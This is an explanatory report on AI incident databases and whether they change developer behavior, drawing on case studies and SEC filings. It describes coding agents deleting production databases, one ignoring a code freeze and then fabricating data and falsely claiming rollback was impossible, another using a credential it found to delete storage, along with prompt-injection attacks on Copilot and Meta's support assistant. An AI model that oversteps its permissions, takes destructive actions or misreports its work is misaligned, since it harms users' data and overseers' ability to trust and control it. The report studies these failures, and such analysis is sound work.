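# Why AI incident and risk databases rarely change developer behavior

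## What the databases hold and what counts as changing a developer's behavior

AI incident and risk databases are public collections of information about what AI systems have done wrong or might do wrong. Some record events in which an AI system harmed people. Others list flaws in particular products, sort possible harms into categories, or gather government laws and strategies on AI. Nonprofits, universities and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, maintain many of the best-known databases. Their maintainers hope that developers (organizations that build or train AI systems), deployers (organizations that put them to use) and governments will learn from them and act differently.

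It is easy to measure a database's size but much harder to establish whether any developer acted on an entry. The answer depends on what counts as acting on one.

### Four kinds of database

Incident trackers collect events, mostly from news reports. The AI Incident Database (AIID) and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) stand out as prominent and regularly maintained, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). AIID is run by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. AIID's editors added 148 entries between May and July 2026, bringing the numbering to 1618, as Atherton reported in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). A full download in January 2025 held 874 incidents, according to *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), so the collection has nearly doubled in a year and a half. AIID's own page lists its current users as system architects,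 product developers, public relations managers, researchers and the general public. AIAAIC describes itself as an independent public-interest initiative, and it covers controversies about algorithms and automation as well as AI.

The OECD runs a far larger tracker, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), primarily for policymakers and secondarily for AI practitioners. On December 3, 2026, AIM's front page showed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, up from 17,629 in the OECD's mid-September count. In those eleven weeks, AIM gained more entries than AIID has gathered in its whole existence. Much of the difference arises because language models pick AIM's entries from the daily news, while human editors decide what goes into AIID.

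A fourth tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, draws all of its 1,600 incidents from AIID and uses a language model to sort them by cause, type of risk and severity. The aim is to make them more useful for policy.

None of these totals measures how dangerous AI has become. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often each use does harm. The number of incidents in a tracker can therefore double while the systems it covers get safer.

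Vulnerability registries list specific flaws in products and give each one an identifier. They are all modeled on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the shared numbering system for publicly known software flaws. According to the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the nonprofit MITRE operates CVE, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency pays for it, and anyone who needs to match data between security tools can use the list. CyberScoop, a security news site, put the total at 270,768 records in 2024. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* shows 47,801 more in 2025 and 106,057 in the first eleven months of 2026, which brings the total past 400,000. The fastest growth came after the April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find software flaws on its own.

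CVE covers software in general, and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a project of the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, tries to do something similar for AI. AVID differs from AIID in its reproducible detail, down to the specific model and dataset. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* says AVID is intended for auditors assessing a system and developers building one. AVID is far smaller than CVE. It opened with 13 "vulnerabilities" (general ways of failing) and 5 "reports" (single examples of one). The 2026 relaunch added 277 reports, some of which duplicate CVE records, but no vulnerabilities because, as Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID*, the field has yet to agree on what an AI vulnerability is.

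Risk catalogs classify harms that AI might cause, which their compilers draw from published frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Repository, from the same group as the MIT tracker, sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. A second scheme sorts them by whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The group addresses its work to governments, companies and researchers. A catalog entry describes a type of harm, so it has no date, no victim and usually no developer who could be expected to respond.

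Policy observatories collect AI laws, strategies and indicators for governments. The main example is OECD.AI, the website that also hosts AIM. Its OECD material includes toolkits for officials, reports on definitions and documents from international processes such as the G7's. This material is most relevant to people who draft rules, and it might affect developers only years later, through a law.

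Entries of these kinds differ widely in what a reader can do with them. A CVE record identifies code that somebody can patch. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) observes that such a flaw exists "at rest", before anyone gets hurt, whereas many AI harms appear only when a system meets a use it cannot handle. Its example is a hiring model trained on biased records, which reproduces its data faithfully and has no defective line of code to repair. A reader of an incident report about that model learns that something went wrong but not what to change.

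### What counts as an incident

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists four kinds of harm: injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event a hazard if the harm has not happened but plausibly could.

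AIID defines incidents more loosely than the OECD, whose wording requires that harm actually resulted. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), AIID counts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". Near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) therefore count as incidents, as injuries do. AIAAIC also counts events that only potentially cause harm. Legislators have written narrower definitions for the events that companies must report.

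In practice, the OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards is less clear than its definitions suggest. AIM's entries for December 2, 2026 include, as an incident, a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of copying the Dutch company Icecat's product database, although the harm is still only alleged by Icecat, which brought the suit. The hazards include Elon Musk's remarks in interviews that AI could lead to human extinction and a talk in which the Greek prime minister warned students about deepfakes. Both may be worth a policymaker's attention, but neither gives a developer anything to fix. A study that treated all 19,565 entries as missed chances to improve a product would badly overstate how much developers had ignored.

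### The promise of a shared memory

Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, began work on AIID in late 2018 with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that technology companies fund. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) argued for the database on the grounds that AI systems cause harm without any "collective memory of their failings", so companies keep making the same mistakes. The paper's two models are CVE and aviation's shared records of accidents and close calls.

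McGregor illustrates the idea with imagined readers. A product manager specifying a recommender system for children searches the database, finds that YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos, and writes requirements to prevent a repeat. An engineer building a self-driving car learns that a camera in China mistook a face printed on the side of a bus for a jaywalker, and adds such images to the safety tests. Linking to a documented harm also gives an employee a better chance of persuading colleagues to act, and once somebody has listed the bad outcomes "it becomes impossible to proceed in ignorance of harms".

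That last phrase reflects an assumption that developers repeat failures mainly because they did not know about them or could not find them at the right moment. Where that is true, a searchable archive is a sensible remedy. But a company can also proceed knowing about a harm because the fix is expensive, nobody knows of one, or a competitor is about to launch, and an archive does little about any of those. The paper did not test whether ignorance was a bigger obstacle than these other reasons. As early signs of adoption, it lists requests to collaborate from accounting firms, consultancies, law firms, research institutes and academics, but none from AI developers.

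Five years after publication, the founder's assessment is mixed. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) says that *The Guardian* used AIID's analysis in its reporting on deepfake fraud, and that AIID laid foundations for the OECD's common reporting framework, which prompted work at two standards bodies. McGregor also says the project's output has helped thousands of researchers, educators and engineers build safer systems, but names no product that changed. The network in which companies and governments would share incident data "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

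The same post mentions that many companies collect user complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws. A developer with a working complaints desk already has a record of its own failures, probably a more detailed one than any outsider could assemble from newspapers, but it lacks a similar record of other developers' failures. If a public tracker adds anything distinctive, it is most likely to do so at a company that had no part in the original event.

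### From event to decision

For an entry to change anything, a chain of things has to happen. Another of McGregor's examples, about machine translation, shows the steps.

1. An event occurs. A social media user posted "good morning", the platform's software translated it as "attack them", and the mistake led to the user's arrest.
2. Someone turns it into an entry. In AIID this is incident 72.
3. Someone diagnoses it, working out why the system failed and what would have helped. In McGregor's account no technical fix could rule out such errors at the time, but a clear label telling readers that a machine had produced the translation would reduce the risk.
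4. The entry and the diagnosis reach a reader with power over a decision. McGregor imagines a risk officer at another social network that is about to launch automatic translation.
5. That reader decides something: to add the label, say, or to delay the launch.
6. Someone checks that the change worked, for instance by testing whether people who see the label stop taking bad translations at face value.

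The arrest was real and the risk officer is hypothetical. McGregor's story also stops at step four, with an officer who has learned something.

Losses along such a chain compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links between these steps held half the time, independently of the others. Only about 3 events in 100 would then lead to a change that anyone had checked, even though no single link was especially weak. A low rate of change is therefore not enough by itself to identify which link to repair. Companies can also skip steps, for example by withdrawing a product before anyone understands the failure.

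Step four depends partly on whether the entry answers the reader's question. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed safety practitioners in government, industry, civil society and universities, who consistently wanted to know which harms were becoming more frequent or severe, and which mattered for a particular setting. A list of events doesn't directly show either.

The decision in step five can change training, deployment or regulation. A change in training alters the model through its data, its fine-tuning or the tests it must pass. In the translation case, the developer might retrain the system on more examples of the language it got wrong. A change in deployment alters how people use the same model, through labels, filters, limits on access, human review or withdrawal, and a deployer can often make it without the developer. A change in regulation alters what the law requires, such as a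 duty to label every machine translation. Different people make these decisions, on different timescales, and success with one is little evidence of success with the others. The achievements that McGregor lists for AIID are real, but they mostly relate to regulation and standards and could have happened without any model being trained differently.

### When a database deserves credit

Companies change their products constantly, and some of those changes will follow a database entry by coincidence. Crediting the database requires three things to be true:

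1. The change came after the entry.
2. The people who made the decision used the entry.
3. No other channel would have produced the same change.

Checking the first mostly means comparing dates, but it rules out more than one might expect. AIID's incident 1538 concerns a Hellobike robotaxi that struck two pedestrians in the Chinese city of Zhuzhou in December 2025, after which the city suspended the service. The suspension was a substantial change in deployment, but AIID's editors didn't create the entry until mid-2026, and its title already reports the suspension, so the database could not have caused it.

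The second condition is uptake, which means demonstrable use of a database's contents at a decision point, when someone can still alter training, release, operation or law. Evidence could include meeting minutes, a launch checklist that cites an incident number, or testimony from the people involved. General statements about popularity are not enough. The OECD team behind AIM describes it as widely used by the international policy and research community. That may well be right, but it doesn't show uptake, because a researcher can download the data for a paper without altering anyone's product.

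The third condition is the hardest to show, in large part because trackers compile their entries from public reports. By the time an entry exists, the event has normally reached the press, and often a court or a regulator too, so the developer has probably already heard from journalists and lawyers. If it then fixes the product, the entry is one of several possible causes and seldom the earliest. Vulnerability registries have a related problem, because the vendor of the flawed product often issues the CVE record itself and knew about the flaw before the public did.

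There is also no natural comparison group. AIID is free to everyone, so it is hard to compare companies that had access to it with similar companies that did not. Firms rarely publish the internal deliberations that would settle the question.

The third condition can also understate the databases' influence if applied strictly. Suppose a lawsuit and a database entry both push a company toward the same fix, and either would have been enough. Then neither meets the condition, although the company plainly responded to outside pressure. A more reasonable version would count an entry that made the change earlier, larger or more likely. It would also allow for indirect influence, since an engineer may follow a standard without knowing that its drafters relied on incident records. Failing the test leaves a database's influence unproven but doesn't show that it had no effect.

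Some cases could come close to passing, most likely those in which a company with no part in the original event acted on an entry about something few outlets had covered. AIID holds such entries. In 2026 Atherton worked backward through local reporting from Kosovo to recover incidents that had received little or no attention abroad. A foreign developer who acted on one of those would have had few other ways of hearing about it.

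Evidence of that kind could come from the system that Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton describe. Trustible, a company that sells AI governance software and sponsors AIID, uses a language model to write a short statement of intended use for each incident and for each AI project in a client's inventory, then matches the statements by similarity. A reviewer at a firm building a coding assistant can thus see an incident involving another company's assistant. If Trustible or its clients logged which entry reached which reviewer and what the reviewer then did, the log would provide direct evidence about the second condition and some evidence about the third. Kornilova and colleagues describe the matching method but do not report any decision that changed because of a match.

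## How an event becomes a database entry and what the entry leaves out

Trustible's matching system, like any search tool, can only return what an entry contains. Much of the detail an engineer would want is missing by the time an event becomes an entry, some of it because the company involved never shared it.

### From the harm to the news

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters a harm must pass through to appear in a public database. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

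A chatbot that gives an American user a shocking answer passes all six easily, because the answer goes viral and the company issues a public statement. The paper contrasts this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people from certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to fight it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. A developer who used a tracker to decide which risks deserve engineering time would therefore see too many sudden, dramatic failures in consumer products and too few slow ones.

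Companies miss incidents too, even with full access to their own systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. They also note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for this. AIID accepts near misses, but these seldom make the news and companies rarely report incidents themselves, so the trackers have few ways to learn about them.

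Entries vary enormously in how many instances of harm they cover. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which together covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Six entries concerned individual people, and three were composites, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users.

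### Human editors and automated clustering

AIID depends on people sending in articles. By the time Mengesha and colleagues wrote, it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Some contributors run keyword searches or use machine translation to cover foreign news, but most submit articles they happen to come across, so coverage depends heavily on what a hundred or so people read. An editor decides whether each submitted article describes a distinct incident and whether AIID already has it.

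The editors' decisions can be hard. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm began to influence decisions. It is also unclear when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. An editor could reasonably treat the scandal as one incident or as one per family, and AIID has a single entry for it.

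AIID's editors proposed grouping recurring failures as "variants" under the first known case. A variant has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system. This saves a lot of duplicate work, but an editor can apply the rule properly only after finding out the causes.

A news intelligence platform supplies AIM with clusters of articles about the same event, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither. AIM publishes a machine-written summary with an explanation of the label. The system processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it may file later coverage of an event as a separate event. This is a serious weakness for anyone interested in causes, because the first reports mostly establish that something went wrong. The analysis tends to come weeks or months later, when AIM is least likely to connect it to the original entry.

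The two methods gave different results for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, which deleted several users' data in July 2026. AIM combined the reports into one entry, the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), dated July 12. AIID has separate entries for deletions on July 10 and July 13, each listing the commands the agent ran. AIID's entries would be more useful to an engineer, but they took longer to appear. AIID's numbering had only reached 1618 by the end of July, and these entries are numbers 1671 and 1672, so if the editors number entries in order, they created both in August at the earliest.

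### Labels for harm and labels for cause

Once an entry exists, someone can classify it by harm, cause or both. A harm label records what kind of damage occurred and to whom, while a cause label records why the system behaved as it did, which a developer needs to know to fix it.

AIID hosts several sets of labels. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers harm. It separates tangible harm, meaning observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm such as a violation of rights. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), covers causes. It records the system's purpose, the technique it used, and the technical fault that probably led to the failure. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, AIID had more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET labels and 188, only about a quarter, had GMF labels. Sidhu and colleagues found in 2026 that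 no set of labels yet covered the whole database.

Harm is easier to label than its technical cause because it is usually the reason for the news story. A reporter can establish that a car crashed without knowing what its software detected. Paeth and colleagues mention accidents involving the same models of self-driving vehicle, some after unexpected braking on a highway and others after the software misread a stop sign. Those faults need different repairs, but the published reports often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart.

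GMF handles thin evidence honestly by labeling each cause "known" or "potential" and keeping the passage and reasoning behind the label. But an engineer would still have to investigate a potential cause before knowing what to repair. GMF also fits poorly where nothing malfunctioned, as when a fraudster makes a convincing deepfake with a tool that worked as designed.

AIID also uses machine-assigned labels from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's two schemes. The causal labels, which show things like whether a human or an AI was responsible, may help a policymaker count incidents but are much too coarse for debugging.

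In an earlier version of its tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the developer was unknown in almost half of reported incidents. Deepfakes probably account for some of these, since a fake video rarely shows which tool made it. When the developer is unknown, nobody can send the entry to the people who built the system.

Better reporting would help, but Paeth and colleagues argue that some uncertainty would remain even if the law required companies to report. They distinguish facts that outsiders can't get from facts that nobody can recover. A company's logs may never have captured the relevant input, or someone may have destroyed them. A customer may have altered the system with their own data. Logs alone also can't establish whether the harm would have happened anyway. Paeth and colleagues recommend investigating regardless, as people do in aviation and cybersecurity. That seems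 right, but an investigator with incomplete logs is still far better placed to work out what happened than a database editor with a news article.

### What an engineer would need

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out the evidence that would identify a cause. They focus on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Their framework has three groups of causes:

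- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent. They include training data, human feedback, training methods, the standing instructions known as a system prompt, and the software that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the situation, such as an ambiguous task, a tool with excessive permissions, or a web page containing malicious instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice an input, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry that action out. The term describes the agent's behavior and does not imply a human-like mind.

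Suppose an agent follows instructions hidden in a web page and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The developer could improve the filter on incoming text, and whoever deployed the agent could block sites known to carry such instructions. Neither could tell what to fix from a report that the agent "leaked data."

To find out which causes applied, Ezell and colleagues want three kinds of information. Activity logs would show the prompts, the model's written reasoning, its actions and their results. System documentation would identify the exact model version and settings, along with recent changes to training or software. Information about the tools would cover the agent's permissions, how it obtained its credentials, and any errors. They find that AIID and AIM lack this key information because both draw on news articles. Much of it is commercially or personally sensitive, and companies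 also have legal reasons for keeping it private.

A vulnerability registry may also leave out why a system failed. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed an attacker to extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. It had a CVE number, public advisories and a fix from Microsoft, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the attacker's text for a user's request or had recognized it as malicious and complied anyway. A developer of a similar assistant would want to know which, because better recognition of malicious text would solve only the first problem.

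Even a developer with full access to the records may not be able to determine what caused an incident. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model became excessively flattering. OpenAI had all the relevant records, but its explanation was still tentative. It suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have caused the problem in combination.

An investigator who starts from a database entry could also easily find that the logs have been deleted. At the time of the paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. For example, the AI Incident Database's page *Software developers* includes Incident 1673, in which a Gemini 3.5 coding agent reportedly took a web portal offline on May 20, 2026. The incident's number suggests that the database's editors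 created the entry more than two months later, by which time a company with a 30-day policy would have deleted the logs.

### Coding agents that deleted live databases

Coding agents given routine tasks have deleted companies' production databases, the live ones that hold customer data. This failure has recurred often enough to show what people can learn from a series of entries. It is a favorable case for the trackers because many of the victims are programmers who can read a command history and publish it, which a rejected loan applicant can't do.

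In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent deleted the live database anyway. According to Fortune (2025), the deleted data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* adds that the agent fabricated data and wrongly claimed the database could not be rolled back, which delayed recovery.

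Another developer could learn from that summary that an instruction not to change anything doesn't stop an agent that still has permission to delete, and that a user shouldn't rely on the agent to judge whether data is recoverable. But the entry doesn't identify the underlying model or the agent's credentials. It also doesn't make clear whether the freeze was a technical lock that failed or only a request in words. Fortune's article includes the agent's explanation that it had panicked when its queries came back empty, but the agent generated that explanation when questioned afterwards, and it can't replace a log. Ezell and colleagues warn that even the reasoning a model writes out before acting doesn't always match how it reached its decision.

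Replit's chief executive apologized, according to the headline of the AI Incident Database (AIID)'s *Report 5577* (2025). The company also announced that it would separate development databases from production ones, according to Briefly's *Local Tech Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates Cover-Up*. That remedy was probably the most useful fact for a rival company, but AIID's summary omits it, even though the database marks the incident "Responded". The machine-written entry in the OECD's AIM, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to "permanent data loss", but according to Briefly's summary, Replit later restored the database.

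In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help move a website using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026) explains the resulting accident step by step. Terraform uses a "state file" to track what already exists, but Grigorev had left that file on an old computer, so Terraform began building duplicates of everything. During the cleanup, Grigorev gave the agent an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it and restored the old state file, which listed the live DataTalks.Club course platform, then ran a command to destroy everything on the list. This deleted the platform's database and its automated backups. Amazon found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it a day later.

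The AI Incident Database's summary of *Incident 1424* mentions the old state file and the destroy command, so it nearly explains what went wrong. A developer of coding agents could learn from it to show users exactly what such a command will delete and to require their approval. The summary leaves out that Claude had advised keeping the new site separate from the course platform, and that Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The entry also contains no model version, permission settings, or response from Anthropic.

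Grigorev made the documented changes himself, including backups outside Terraform's control, a daily test that a backup can be restored, and a rule that agents no longer run Terraform commands. All of this is in the post, which AIID links to, so a reader who follows the link learns far more than one who reads only the summary. The OECD's AIM entry, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), is dated nine days after the event. Its summary attributes the incident to overreliance and insufficient safeguards, which is fair to Grigorev's account but would direct a reader's attention more to the user than to the product.

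PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a test environment when the agent hit a mismatch in account credentials. Gizmochina reported that the agent searched the code, found an access token in another file and used it to delete a storage volume. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, the company hosting the data, and also erased the backups. The OECD's AIM entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), puts the resulting outage at 30 hours.

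The main lesson of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* is that the token gave broad access when the task needed very little. A hosting company could issue narrower tokens, and the maker of a coding agent could stop the agent from using credentials it happens to find. The database's summary reports that Railway helped recover the data and patched its safeguards, but not what the patch does. It doesn't report any changes by Cursor or Anthropic, or which approvals the agent needed before acting.

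The MIT labels for this incident are identical to those for Replit's: a lack of capability or robustness, caused by an AI, unintentionally, after deployment. But Replit's agent ignored an explicit freeze, while the agent in this incident found a powerful credential that had been left accessible. The labels are accurate in both cases, but they would not help anyone choose between the fixes.

On July 10, 2026, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent deleted most of the files in investor Matt Shumer's home directory. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a secondary agent expanded a shorthand for a folder into the wrong path and then ran a delete command on it. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reported a similar account from the developer Joey Kudish, in which a secondary agent received an incorrect or incomplete path and began deleting files. Together,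 these reports suggest testing whether an agent checks the final path before deleting anything.

Three days after Shumer's loss, the model emptied a production database belonging to the software engineer Bruno Lemos. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* is unusually specific about how, but even this entry's summary covers only part of what Ezell and colleagues would ask for:

| What an investigator needs | What AIID's summary of Incident 1672 provides |
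|---|---|
| Model and settings | The name GPT-5.6 Sol, but no settings |
| Instructions | A paraphrase of Lemos's request for sample data for local testing; no system prompt |
| Actions | A test run, then a cleanup command that emptied the users table and tables linked to it; no full log |
| Written reasoning | Nothing |
| Access | The address for the test database pointed to the live one; nothing about required approvals |
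| Training and recent changes | Nothing |
| Remedy | OpenAI "was adding safeguards"; no details |

The best lesson is in the row on access, which is that an agent could check whether a supposed test database is live before running anything destructive. OpenAI's promise of safeguards is much less useful to other developers, who can't copy or test a measure that nobody has described.

The summary also omits how much OpenAI already knew. According to Hyrax's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Deleting Production Data* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, OpenAI published a system card for the model on June 26, two weeks before launch, in which it classified this kind of failure as "severity-3 misalignment" based on three internal incidents. AIM's entry also mentions OpenAI's prior warnings. If Hyrax's account is right, OpenAI would hardly have needed a public database to learn that the problem existed. A database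 could still have helped customers decide how much access to give the model.

AIID links similar incidents inconsistently, so a reader can miss earlier cases. Its tag page *LLM-integrated code assistants* lists the Replit incident and both GPT-5.6 Sol deletions, but not DataTalks.Club or PocketOS. The editors linked the two Sol entries to each other, and Replit's to a similar deletion by Google's Gemini. On the PocketOS page, software chose all the "similar incidents" by comparing text: a video game with an unbalanced AI, a security robot that fell into a fountain, and the theft of cryptocurrency from a fund called the DAO. The same editor, Daniel Atherton, handled all five entries on database and file deletions, so the links may be missing more because he lacked time than because he didn't know about the other cases.

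On July 28, fifteen days after Lemos lost the database, a similar loss occurred with another company's model. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, a Claude Opus 5 agent was repairing a personal project's database. It ran a tool that needs a disposable database, but gave it the live database's address. The tool dropped all 22 tables, though the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

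AIID's entry on Lemos's database apparently didn't exist yet, so it could not have prevented this. But together the two entries point to the same mistake, and a developer could easily test for it. They could give an agent a setup in which the "test" address leads to a dummy production database, and see whether the agent stops before deleting anything.

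## What companies have been measured to do after a recorded incident

Outsiders cannot easily check whether the companies that make coding agents changed their products after the database deletions, because companies rarely publish changes to their training data, launch tests or default permissions. Researchers comparing many companies have therefore relied on documents that companies do publish.

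The largest study of this kind uses filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies registered with the SEC must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, mostly in the Risk Factors section of their annual reports. They have good reason to do this carefully because, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a false or incomplete disclosure can lead to SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or criminal charges. If an incident changes how a company's management sees a risk, that change could plausibly appear in the next filing. Disclosure in filings may also affect conduct, since injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records.

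### Securities filings before and after 1,901 incidents

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (*Whose Risks Count?*, 2026) combined AIID, AIAAIC and AIM into one list of 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, after merging duplicates and removing AIM entries that involved no actual harm. They also collected 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They excluded three-quarters of the incidents because no company involved files with the SEC. To compare filings from before and after an incident, they also needed an annual report from before it and another regular report from after it, which left 1,901 incidents.

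The researchers matched incidents to companies' annual filings by type of risk, because a filing written in February can't describe an accident that happens in June. They used the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository as the types. A language model assigned a type to each incident and to each passage in the filings that disclosed an AI risk. Its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

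Two incidents from November 2024 show how the matching works. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed that type of risk in the filing before the incident and the one after it. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet disclosed no risk of that type in either filing.

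Each incident falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident and whether it did so afterwards. Reporting the incident itself also counts as disclosure afterwards.

| | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Risk type not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed after** | Covered: 845 (44.5%) | Eventually disclosed: 99 (5.2%) |
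| **Not disclosed after** | Dropped: 7 (0.4%) | Missed: 950 (50.0%) |

In half of the incidents, therefore, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or afterward. Disclosure for the other half is weaker than it looks, because a very general warning counts as a match. When Microsoft's Bing Chat made things up in long conversations, the incident counted as covered because Microsoft had written that "AI algorithms may be flawed." In a check of 94 covered incidents, the matched passage described the relevant kind of harm in 89, but nearly half of those matches relied on general statements like Microsoft's.

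A warning that a company published before an incident can't show how it responded, so Allmendinger and colleagues compared the warning in each of 845 such cases with the company's next regular filing. In 378 cases the text was identical. In another 368 the company had changed the wording without adding anything about that type of risk, and in 66 it had added something about the risk but nothing about the event. Only 23 revisions referred to the incident's technology, product or harm, and in the remaining 10 cases the company reported the incident itself.

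About 1% of the 1,901 incidents led to a revision in a company filing specific to the incident, and companies themselves reported 1.7%. Tesla made one of these revisions in July 2022, when it named its Full Self-Driving feature in a filing after a fatal crash. Meta's response was more typical after hackers talked its AI support assistant into giving them control of Instagram accounts in April 2026. Meta had already warned of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents" in its January report, and it reworded the warning in its next filing without acknowledging that the risk had become real.

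So the most carefully regulated public account of a company's risks hardly ever changes in response to a particular AI incident. This doesn't mean that the companies broke the law. A single misleading picture in Google Search probably doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to buy Alphabet shares, so Alphabet has no duty to mention it.

### Which harms reach the filings

Companies disclosed the risk types of 67% of system failures (malfunctions, false outputs and security attacks), but only 2% of social harms, such as disinformation, damage to the news ecosystem and concentration of power. Harms that are spread across the public rarely give any one person a claim against the company.

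This gap also appears within single companies, so it doesn't simply reflect which companies have which incidents. Alphabet had previously disclosed the risk types of 66% of its system failures and none of its social harms. The figures were 60% and 0% for Microsoft, and 61% and 4% for Meta.

The size of the gap depends on how finely the researchers sort risks. When they repeated the analysis with MIT's seven broad domains, the share of social harms that companies missed fell from 98% to 58%, compared with 33% for system failures. Allmendinger and colleagues prefer the finer categories because the broad ones would count a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers as disclosure of harm to the news ecosystem. That seems reasonable, but some companies do warn about related harms, so the 2% figure is best read as showing that companies hardly ever describe these social harms specifically.

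### Why disclosure rose after 2022

The share of incidents that companies missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but the details give little evidence that companies learned from the growing record of incidents.

The researchers found 972 occasions on which a company disclosed a type of AI risk for the first time. Only 6% came within a year of an incident of the same type at that company, so companies' own incidents can't explain most of the rise. Incidents may still have an effect, because many companies had no such incident to react to. A proper test would compare those companies with the ones that did.

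Companies could also have learned from one another's failures, which is the purpose of a shared database. An incident of the same type at another company preceded 98% of the first disclosures, but this is weak evidence of learning, because incidents are now so common that almost any disclosure would follow one, whether or not anybody at the company had heard of it.

Microsoft disclosed five types of AI risk in 2018, but by the end of 2022 no more than 5% of companies had disclosed any one of them. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies began to disclose many types of risk at about the same time, which suggests a common cause. Before the release, only one company had disclosed the risk that AI would help with cyberattacks or weapons, but by the third quarter of 2026, 45% had. New European and American rules on AI appeared in the same period, and the data can't separate their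 effects from ChatGPT's.

Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which companies' warnings about cybersecurity risks were associated with later breaches. That association weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include the warnings regardless of their exposure. More disclosure can therefore make it harder to tell which companies have a problem.

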